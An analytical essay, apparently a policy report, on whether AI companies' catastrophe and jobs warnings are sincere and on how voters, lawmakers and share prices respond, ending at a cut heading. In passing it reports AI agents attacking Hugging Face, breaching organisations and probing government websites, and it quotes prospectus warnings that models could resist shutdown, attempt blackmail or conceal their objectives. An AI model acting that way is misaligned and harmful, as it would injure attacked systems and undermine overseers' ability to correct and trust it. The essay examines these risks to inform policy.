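Private statements can help show whether executives believe their public warnings. Some of Altman's early emails became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In May 2015 he told Musk he thought almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. This fits what he was writing in public at the time, though it shows ambition as well as fear and doesn't show what he believes now. Anthropic's private messages have not become public in the same way. Evan Hubinger's estimate and Jacob Coxon's resignation suggest that the fear inside the company is real. Coxon claims that executives tone it down for the press, in which case the public warnings are too mild to be hype.

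Companies' positions on rules that would bind them are also evidence of their motives, and OpenAI's record here is poor. In June 2023, weeks after Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing system, TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, which is a respectable position, but it was also convenient because Congress was not passing any.

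Anthropic has a better, though imperfect, record. It asked California to weaken SB 1047 before concluding that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and in 2025 it endorsed SB 53. That endorsement required little sacrifice, because the law mostly requires things Anthropic already did and the fines are tiny.

Townhall complains that Amodei's September essay doesn't mention product liability, which would cost Anthropic more than audits. Constantin (2026) says in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Europe is about to apply strict liability to software, so victims won't have to prove negligence. But liability is a poor test of sincerity, because a company that believed its own warnings would expect enormous claims and so have more to fear from liability than one that secretly thought its models were harmless.

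A warning is more believable if the speaker loses something by giving it, since a speaker with nothing to lose may not mean it. Clark's essay on fear made Anthropic an enemy in the White House, but the financial cost is harder to estimate.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is weak evidence that the company's warnings are costly, though some people cite it. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, which threatened its business with the military and with military contractors. The designation followed a disagreement over contract terms, not the publication of a risk scenario. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue to keep a limit on how customers use its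 models, but a company could be firm about surveillance and still exaggerate the danger of extinction. The dispute also brought Anthropic publicity, and within days Claude was the most popular free app in Apple's American store.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is more relevant, because the company acted on the same danger it had described. A cynical company would have had less reason than a sincere one to turn away customers for nine weeks. The evidence would be stronger if the restriction had lasted longer, or if we knew that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone. The GPT-2 decision is weaker evidence of OpenAI's sincerity, since the company had no sales to lose.

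Both companies have promised to admit outside evaluators and give them desks and access badges. Townhall objects that Anthropic is choosing its own inspectors, and Sacks doubts that METR, the group Amodei named, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Letting someone else choose the evaluators would answer both complaints. The promise will become a useful test of the companies' sincerity when an evaluator wants to publish an embarrassing finding.

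## How do the public and lawmakers respond?

Even a sincere warning does little good if people ignore it or respond badly. Researchers have studied this by showing different texts about AI to randomly chosen groups and comparing their answers. Warnings usually make people a little more worried, but they have weaker and less consistent effects on which policies people support.

### Do extinction stories distract people?

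Critics say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 people, mostly Americans, between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, each with a short introduction. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the risks.

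Reading about existential risks raised people's rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. It didn't consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, it raised that concern by 0.18 points.

One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found a small change in the other direction that could easily be chance.

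This is good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget present harms. But participants answered right after reading, and months of news coverage might affect them differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, notes that the experiments also don't show how such stories affect funding and regulators' attention.

### Do warnings about jobs change what people want from government?

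In three experiments run before ChatGPT existed, Baobao Zhang, then a political scientist at MIT, found that raising awareness of automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019). It didn't make people less hostile to globalisation either. Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that participants kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was a much bigger threat to jobs.

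Zhang and Anil Menon later tested whether people would respond more to a danger that seemed close. In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. Together, the three warnings made people more worried about unemployment. But UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the warnings did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining.

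Only the warning with the most distant date, 2060, significantly raised worry about losing a job, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), which suggests that people may have found it more credible. The experiment didn't test that explanation, but it is plausible. AI could do much less in March 2024, when participants read the warnings, than it can now, so they had good reason to doubt that it would replace them by 2026. People might react differently today.

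In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found a clearer effect on policy views. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and showed most of them a statement by a fictitious politician. Among people who saw no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A pessimistic statement, in which the politician predicted fewer jobs and promised to protect workers, raised this share by 6.7 percentage points. A balanced statement raised it by 4.0 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6 points.

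Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups. With roughly 750 people in each group, they could easily have missed a lasting effect of two or three points, but they would probably have noticed one as large as the original effect of 6.7 points.

The pessimistic statement also did not make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two statements made them about three points less willing. Almost 43% of all participants said they would sign one of the petitions, but only about 3% did.

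These results conflict with Menon and Zhang's less than they appear to, because it seems easier to convince people that the government should act than to convince them of what it should do. Battiston and colleagues got their clearest result when they asked whether politicians should do anything at all, while Menon and Zhang asked about particular policies. When Battiston and colleagues offered a list of policies, all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution.

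Other studies disagree about what workers who fear automation want. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (2023), a column reposted on Naked Capitalism, describes an experiment in which this fear led workers to demand higher taxes and more redistribution, and to plan to join a union rather than learn new skills. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, by contrast, finds that worried workers want to slow innovation, with little sign that they want more compensation. Accelerationists could fairly cite this second result, because it suggests that a company publishing a jobs scenario to win support for retraining might instead build support for slowing AI.

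Warnings about jobs seem to move people more than warnings about extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people and existential risk had the least, in every demographic group. Campaigners should probably focus on jobs and children for that reason, but a company trying to inform the public has less reason to, because a risk can be serious even if people find it hard to care about.

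None of these experiments tested a full scenario like those of Anthropic's economists. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a slightly closer test, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*. Some of its 1,500 participants would watch a video about how technology can replace workers, and others would watch one about how it can make workers more productive. The registration contains no results, but the experiment could show whether people respond more when someone explains how the harm would happen.

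### When does fear lead to action?

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples with about 27,000 people in total. On average, a frightening message moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards its advice by 0.29 standard deviations. If you randomly picked one person who had seen such a message and one who hadn't, the first would be closer to following the advice about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

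Some kinds of message worked better than others.

| Type of message | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Says that people can take the recommended action, or that it will work | 0.43 |
| Says neither | 0.21 |
| Recommends doing something once, such as getting a vaccine | 0.43 |
| Recommends doing something repeatedly, such as exercising | 0.21 |
| Stresses that the danger is severe and that the reader is personally at risk | 0.39 |
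| Stresses only that the danger is severe | 0.23 |

The difference between the last two figures is small enough that it could be due to chance. These comparisons are all between different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain part of the gaps. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages reliably backfired. They also found no benefit from making a moderately frightening message very frightening, although only 21 samples tested this.

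The warnings that worked best gave readers something effective to do. Companies' warnings about catastrophe mostly lack this because ordinary readers can do little about the dangers beyond precautions such as keeping offline backups. A company could add "ask your senator to support this bill", but readers know that one letter is very unlikely to change the outcome.

Health messages may be a poor guide to AI for the same reason. At least 202 of the 248 samples concerned health, where people can often protect themselves. Smokers who quit lower their own risk of cancer even if nobody else quits, but voters who support a law on AI are no safer unless it passes and works. Doctors also agree that people should stop smoking, while experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no clear difference between messages about health and those about other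 subjects, but few of their samples covered other subjects.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

No published experiment appears to have shown readers the same warning about AI and randomly attributed it to either an AI company or an independent scientist. This is a serious gap because we can't predict the result. Readers may trust a company less because it has something to sell, or more because it is criticising its own product.

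In the closest randomised study, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans positive or negative claims about AI's effect on the environment. It made little difference whether the claims came from a scientist or a journalist, but the study did not test a speaker who makes money from AI, such as a developer.

Older research gives mixed results on whether frightening messages work better when they come from a credible source. In one experiment that Tannenbaum and colleagues included, a frightening message that told people how to respond had an effect of 0.89 from a highly credible source and 0.31 from a less credible one. In another, the less credible source did slightly better. The two comparisons involved 76 and 30 people, too few to settle the question.

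Focus groups offer the most relevant evidence, though it is weak. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds in which people reacted to a script about AI. In late July, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August round, Engagious replaced their warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents attacking Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious says the change had a "sizable persuasive effect", but gives no figures.

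Engagious also changed other parts of the script between the rounds, such as by adding an admission in August that the danger sounded like science fiction. The sessions weren't a randomised experiment, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for regulation. Still, it makes sense that people who distrust AI executives would respond more to an attack that had already happened than to the executives' opinions.

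A proper test comparing a company, a scientist and a former employee as speakers would need about 4,350 participants, fewer than half as many as Battiston and colleagues surveyed. With around 1,450 participants for each speaker, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points, assuming about 64% of people want the government to intervene.

### What the public and lawmakers wanted before the incidents

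Most American voters supported regulation before they could have heard about the Hugging Face attack. On 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters. Majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach, and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. The 86% figure isn't very informative, because hardly anyone would object to an off switch without hearing about its possible drawbacks.

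People can also want rules without believing the worst scenarios. Participants in the July sessions supported all six policies that Engagious described, such as government tests of AI systems and mandatory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. But the petitions suggest that few of them will do much to get these policies passed, so a politician who ignores them probably loses few votes.

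The share of local policymakers in the United States who thought the government should regulate AI also rose, from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, with the largest increase among Republicans. ChatGPT became popular between the two surveys, so these officials may have been reacting to the technology more than to warnings about it.

State legislators also acted before a serious incident. Illinois's governor signed the last of the three state laws on catastrophic risk on 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. This is the best evidence that warnings can help produce laws without such an incident. Companies deserve only part of the credit, because many scientists had given similar warnings and some companies had lobbied against stricter bills.

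### The politics of September 2026

Congress was already considering the FRONTIER Act when Amodei published his 12 September essay about slowing down. On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). In the same week, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios. That investigation can't have been a response to the essay.

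President Trump rejected the calls for guardrails within two days of the essay. Axios reports that he said the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The essay probably didn't turn him against regulation, though. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how he had already ordered officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework to Congress.

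On 23 September, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that AI could be a risk to everyone, according to the Associated Press. Their invitation to brief the council shows that governments took them seriously, but it doesn't commit anyone to act.

Two days later, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a series of talks on superintelligence. The channel looks like a response to the hacking, and the talks are closer to the global coordination Amodei had asked for, though neither limits what a company can build.

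Trump then signed a voluntary accord on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press calls it a promise by the companies to "self-police". It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor resembles the outside evaluators in Amodei's essay, which suggests the essay had some influence, although Illinois had already made audits compulsory. Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. The accord doesn't slow AI down, so Meta could sign it without dropping its opposition to a coordinated slowdown.

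The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations, and it disclosed another incident in early September. Days before the accord, OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed American government websites, and it paused the training of its latest models. Trump had dismissed guardrails two weeks earlier, so the new incident may have mattered more to him than the essay did. He may also have wanted something to show after the summit, or have preferred a voluntary accord to a bill.

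The warnings and the incidents also strengthened each other. The Hugging Face attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down, so his case would have been much weaker without it. Without years of warnings about AI systems escaping human control, politicians might have treated the attack as an ordinary security breach. The focus groups suggest that the incident was more persuasive to conservatives, whose party controlled Congress and the White House. This gives companies a reason to publish their incidents as well as their scenarios.

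The order of events can also be misleading. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). According to Axios, the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, though people who read the news that day might have thought the essay or the attack had prompted it.

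### Has any government acted on a company's jobs scenario?

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a joint statement on AI and the economy. They warned that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" (Newsday, 2026). They called for more research and for new policies and institutions to make sure that AI complements people and benefits society (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). They also asked policymakers to "build the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer AI (SiliconANGLE, *Prominent economists, tech executives call for new regulatory approach to AI*, 2026).

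The letter isn't fully independent of the companies. Anton Korinek helped to organise it while on leave at Anthropic, and executives at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. But Tom Cunningham, who had left OpenAI after complaining about its research, also helped to organise it, and the signatories included Daron Acemoglu, who is known for doubting AI's economic benefits. In *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026), Acemoglu said that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within the next decade. Many displaced workers would find other jobs, so this isn't a forecast of 10% unemployment.

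The signatories largely agree on the need to prepare, but economists agree less about what is coming. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that the Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists a month before the letter, and half expected no net change in jobs, five expected losses and three expected gains. Cunningham said of the letter that "we are driving in the fog", a line that *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes to Korinek. Like the 2023 statement on extinction, the letter probably attracted so many signatures partly because it was short and general.

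No government appears to have adopted a policy because of a company's jobs scenario. House Democrats scheduled a session on AI policy for the day after the economists' letter, but they must have planned it before the letter came out. New York's question about automation in layoff notices dates from March 2025, two months before Amodei's forecast about jobs. beSpacific mentions the letter alongside China's decision in July 2026 not to set a numerical target for new urban jobs over the next five years. AI may have contributed to that decision, but slower economic growth could also explain it. Anthropic published its own economic scenarios only in September, so governments have had little time to use them.

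Amodei's forecast reached the Senate. When Hawley and Mark Warner introduced their bill on AI-related layoffs in November 2025, Hawley said experts projected that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years, the range Amodei had given in May. But the bill wouldn't provide retraining or compensation for people who lost their jobs, and Congress hasn't passed it.

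## How do investors and markets respond?

Investors may lose money if they dismiss a warning about AI, whereas voters and politicians can dismiss one with little consequence for themselves. American law also entitles investors, and nobody else, to a description of a company's risks before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic had to provide one in October 2026. Its share price now shows each day what investors think the company is worth, but it is much harder to tell from the price what they think of its warnings.

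### What the law requires

A company planning an initial public offering (IPO) files a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The S-1 includes a prospectus for investors, which must describe material risks, meaning those important enough to matter to a reasonable investor. In 1988, the Supreme Court told judges to weigh both how likely an uncertain event is and how much it would matter, so even a small chance of ruin can be material.

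Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement contains a material falsehood, or omits a material fact that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Someone who paid $83 for a share worth $50 on the day of the lawsuit could claim up to $33, unless the company proved that something else caused the fall. Such claims on all 980 million shares in Anthropic's offering could total about $32 billion.

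A 1995 law generally shields listed companies' forecasts from private lawsuits if the companies add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Congress excluded IPOs, where investors have no history of public reports to check a company's promises against. But courts have their own similar doctrine, which covers IPOs and under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading. Listing a danger therefore protects a company against lawsuits over omissions and also helps it defend its optimistic statements.

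A company loses little by listing a danger that never arrives but could lose billions by omitting one that does, so its lawyers will include dangers that nobody at the company worries about. This makes a listed danger less informative to investors. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common.

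The State of AI argued in September that Anthropic had been able to discuss extinction with unusually few consequences, and that this would change once its officers and directors had to sign a filing about it. This is only half right, because investors can sue a company for understating a risk, but hardly anyone sues over an exaggerated one. An S-1 is therefore better evidence that executives are not toning down their fears than that they are not exaggerating them.

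The federal appeals court that covers California has limited vague warnings by letting investors sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing an event as merely possible when it had already happened. Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems before the company filed, so it would risk legal trouble by telling investors only that a model "could" do this.

### Ninety-three pages of risk

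Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October and is available on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Risk factors fill 93 of its 335 pages, or 28%, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and went public in June, used about 38 of 277 pages, or 14%, for risk factors, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

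Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". People inside the company have raised this concern, according to the filing as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*. Anthropic also warns that models could "resist shutdown" or try something like blackmail to keep running. If AI builds its own successors, flaws could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate". Even an accident with a rival's model could cause a "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt Anthropic's business.

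Most of these risk factors are listed without an account of how the harm would happen. The passage on self-improvement comes closest to a scenario because it links causes to effects. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic as writing that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", and that misbehaviour inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. Anthropic adds that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they behave. This passage is also more worrying than the general warning about extinction, because it describes how the company might fail to notice a problem.

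Anthropic wrote less about catastrophe than the page count suggests, because the 93 pages also cover hackers, lawsuits, data centres, a shortage of computing power and the company's dependence on a few large customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. Nolan reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Given that estimate, Anthropic could hardly leave the risk out, but "could pose" is a mild way to describe it.

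Mowshowitz also points to the business plan, from which outsiders may learn more than from the risk factors. On his reading, Anthropic's central aim is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. In September Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, partly because AI was already helping to build its successors. These positions are compatible if he wants everyone to slow down together, but an investor could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will keep going unless there is an agreement.

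SpaceX's risk factors are closer to those of an ordinary technology company with unusual plans. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) describes warnings that data centres in orbit and settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technology. Moneywise's *SpaceX's IPO filing has a whopping 38 pages of risk factors* lists Elon Musk among the risks. Swift's *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (2026) reports that the filing also covers legal and regulatory trouble over xAI's chatbot, Grok.

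SpaceX mostly sells rocket launches and internet access, which explains part of the difference. But both companies develop advanced AI and file under the same law, so the law evidently leaves a lot of room for choice. Readers can learn something from what Anthropic chose to stress, even if they can't from the mere presence of a danger on its list.

Specific risk factors also seem to matter more to investors than vague ones. Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu found in 2016 that share prices and trading responded more strongly to companies' annual reports when the risk factors contained more names, dates and numbers. This suggests that investors would learn more from a measured rate of misbehaviour for each model than from further description of what a model might do.

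### What happened to the shares

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite ample warning. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. It sold about 980 million at $83, in the largest IPO on record. Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026) puts the total at $119.5 billion, including a private sale to other companies and extra shares sold through the banks.

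| Date | Event | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | Offer price | $83.00 |
| 19 November | First trade | $111.50 |
| 24 November | First close below the offer price | $81.91 |
| 25 November | Lowest price during trading | $73.85 |
| 27 November | End of the first full week | $91.88 |
| 3 December | Highest close so far | $121.04 |
| 4 December | Last reported trade | $126.00 |

The last price, from MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%*, is 52% above the offer price, so the word "existential" did not frighten off buyers.

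The offer price already reflected whatever investors made of the warnings, because Anthropic had been talking about catastrophe for years and journalists had reported on a draft of the prospectus in September. So the offering doesn't show that investors ignored the dangers. They might have paid $95 a share for the same company without them. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) quotes an analyst, Trevor Noren, who says the more immediate question for investors is what "model misbehavior" means for Anthropic's growth. That seems a sensible way for an investor to read the list of risks, since a model too unreliable to release earns nothing and nobody can profit from betting on extinction.

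A collapse in the share price wouldn't have proved much either. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) cites a study by the bank Truist of 32 of the biggest IPOs, in which more than half of the stocks fell at least 50% at some point in their first year.

### What other companies tell investors

Most companies write about AI very differently from its developers. Strauss and colleagues studied more than 7,800 company filings on AI in 2025 and found that about two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive. This could mean AI is mostly good for those companies, or that managers like to associate themselves with a fashionable technology. Either way, an investor who reads only company filings will get a more positive picture of AI than its developers give.

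Strauss and colleagues want companies to disclose commercial risks first. Their proposal is practical because auditors can check a contract or a debt, and companies already have a legal duty to report such things. Commercial pressure can also cause other kinds of harm, since a company that badly needs revenue may release a model before finishing its tests.

Outsiders need Anthropic's financial figures to begin to judge how much delaying a model to make it safe would cost the company. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal. That is slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate ($16.96 billion, or $67.8 billion annualized). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that on the day of the listing, Amodei promised to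 take "as long as is necessary" to make sure that models are safe, and not to bend to business pressure. The company held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, so it could afford to keep that promise for a while.

Disclosure to investors can't replace disclosure to the public. Securities law requires companies to disclose risks that could cost shareholders money, but some harms to the public are profitable. If AI put millions of office workers out of work, the companies that sold it might do very well. A prospectus would have to mention those job losses only if the workers' anger, votes or lawsuits could hurt the company.

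### How to isolate a price reaction

Economists use event studies to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They estimate how the share usually moves with the market, then subtract the return they would expect from that pattern from the actual return on the day of the news. The difference is called the abnormal return.

Suppose a staffing agency's shares usually move 1.2% for every 1% move in the market. On the day an AI company publishes a jobs scenario, the market falls 1% and the agency falls 5%. The expected fall was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −3.8%. If the agency's abnormal returns usually have a standard deviation of 1.5%, a move this large would happen by chance on about one day in 90. That is decent evidence that something unusual happened to the agency. But if it had also lost a big client that morning, we couldn't tell from this calculation which news caused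 the abnormal return.

The choice of comparison matters a great deal for AI companies. On 24 November, Anthropic's shares were down 9% and those of two other AI companies, CoreWeave and Nebius, were down 8%, according to Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*. The Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, was down 1.57%. If we assume that Anthropic normally moves one for one with the index, its abnormal return was about −7.4%. Compared with the other two companies, it was only −1%, which is nothing remarkable for such a volatile share. (The three companies' falls come from the first half-hour of trading, and nobody could say how Anthropic "usually" moved when it had been listed for less than a week.)

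The day before, the index had risen 5.8% after Jensen Huang returned to Nvidia, which he had left earlier in the month. *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026) describes how Anthropic's shares fell that day. The company's abnormal return was therefore strongly negative, although it had issued no new warning. *Anthropic Aktie*, a German report on that week, concludes that newly listed shares move more with their sector than with their own news. It would therefore be a mistake to blame every fall on Amodei's essays.

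### The story that moved the market

The clearest case of a scenario moving share prices came from outside the AI industry. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, which sells research to investors, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a memo written as if in June 2028. Its writers call it a scenario, not a prediction.

In the story, AI causes an economic crisis because it works very well. Companies replace office workers and spend the savings on more AI, which lets them replace more workers. Workers who lose good salaries spend less, so other companies lose revenue and make cuts too. AI agents also shop around for customers, which destroys the profits of businesses that depend on fees and customer habit, such as card networks and delivery apps. Software companies default on their loans, and then homeowners default on their mortgages. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, and the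 S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls 38% from its peak. Anthropic's economists later left the loop between layoffs and spending out of their model.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell about 1%. American Express and DoorDash, which both appear in the story, fell roughly 7% each. If American Express normally moves 1.2% for each 1% move in the index, its abnormal return was about −6%.

Plenty of other news could have moved the market that day. On the previous Friday, the Supreme Court had struck down many of President Trump's tariffs, and he announced new ones over the weekend. Anthropic had also released a tool that Friday for finding security flaws, and on Monday it advertised Claude's ability to modernise programs written in COBOL, an old programming language. Shares in IBM, which makes money from the computers that run such programs, fell 13%.

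The differences between companies are more informative than the fall in the index. Neither tariffs nor COBOL explains why card and delivery companies fell so much further than the market. The story probably moved those shares, though we can't say exactly how much. It probably had little effect on IBM's shares, and it would be wrong to attribute the index's whole decline to it. The index recovered much of its loss the next day.

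Strangely, the story contained no new facts. Investors already knew how American Express makes its money and roughly what AI could do. A scenario can apparently change prices just by connecting things people already know, or by making them expect others to sell.

### Days when AI companies published or launched something

No published event study appears to have tested how share prices respond when AI developers publish risk scenarios. The publication dates would make any effect hard to isolate. Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs appeared on 28 May 2025, when the S&P 500 fell by about half a percent. That evening Nvidia published its quarterly results and a federal court ruled against Trump's tariffs, and the next day the index rose slightly. Amodei published his September 2026 essay on a Saturday, when the markets were closed. His message about misuse, economic disruption and loss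 of control came out on the day of Anthropic's Nasdaq debut, when its shares fell from $111.50 to around $99 as early buyers took profits and the main indexes fell, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

Product launches have coincided with much bigger share-price moves than essays have. In early February 2026 Anthropic released tools that automate legal and other office work, and Caproasia blames the release for a $285 billion fall in the value of software, financial and asset management companies. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information, lost about 16% in a day. The $285 billion figure is less reliable than the overall pattern, because software shares had already been falling for weeks and the release did not cause all of the loss. Still, it makes sense that investors would respond more to a product that competes with a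 company today than to a description of what might compete with it in 2030.

Researchers would also have to choose likely winners and losers before looking at the prices. A warning that AI will replace office workers is bad news for a staffing agency, but it may be good news for Nvidia. If one falls 3% and the other rises 3%, an index containing both might not move. Averaging over many publications would make smaller effects detectable. If a group's abnormal return varies by 2% on a normal day, a single event has to move it by about 4% to stand out. With 16 separate events, an average effect of 1% would be enough (4% / √16). Huang's claim that warnings scare off investors remains untested until someone does such a study.

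### Can accurate information do harm?

In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that true information can make people worse off by arriving before they have bought insurance. For example, ten translators might know that AI will end one of their careers, at a cost of $500,000, but not know whose. Each could pay $50,000 into a shared fund to compensate whoever loses their career. If someone publishes that person's name before the group signs up, the other nine will refuse to pay and that person will bear the whole loss. Publishing the name doesn't save any jobs, and all ten would have voted beforehand to keep it secret.

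Today's AI scenarios are too vague to do much harm of this kind, because they don't identify which translator will lose. Reliable forecasts for each occupation could do more harm, since private insurers might stop covering the occupations most at risk. But Hirshleifer assumes that the translators can only trade on the information. If the translator who will lose could retrain in time, publishing the name might save more than the lost insurance was worth. A government could also set up the insurance before publishing the forecast, or require everyone to join.

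Anthropic's prospectus warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI accident. Insurers stay away from this risk because the possible loss is enormous and they don't know how likely it is. Better information might bring some of them back.

In 2002, Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin described another way public information can do harm. Investors want to know what a share is worth, but they also want to guess what other investors will think. Because everyone knows that everyone else has seen a public report, it helps investors predict what others will do, so they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies.

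Suppose each investor has a private estimate of a company's value, with an average squared error of 1, and cares three times as much about matching the other investors as about being right. A public report then appears, with errors independent of those in the private estimates. In Morris and Shin's model, each investor gives the report a weight of *α* / (*α* + 0.25*β*), where *α* is one divided by the report's average squared error and *β* is one divided by the private estimate's average squared error.

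| Report's average squared error | Weight it deserves | Weight investors give it | Average squared error of investors' final estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No report | – | – | 1.00 |
| 8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

A poor report makes investors' estimates worse because they rely on it too much. If everyone gave it the weight it deserved, their estimates would improve slightly. A report as accurate as investors' own estimates helps even though they rely on it too much. In 2006, the economist Lars Svensson used this point to argue that the model mostly supports openness, because public information does harm only when it is much less accurate than what people already know.

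The Citrini story fits the top of the table fairly well. People who had followed American Express for years probably had better information about its future than the memo contained, but some may have sold because they expected others to. A developer's report on what its models can do is more likely to belong at the bottom, since nobody outside the company has better information. If the same developer speculates about banks or consumer spending, it loses this advantage, but investors may still give its guesses too much weight because it is famous.

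### What happened when regulators published bank stress tests

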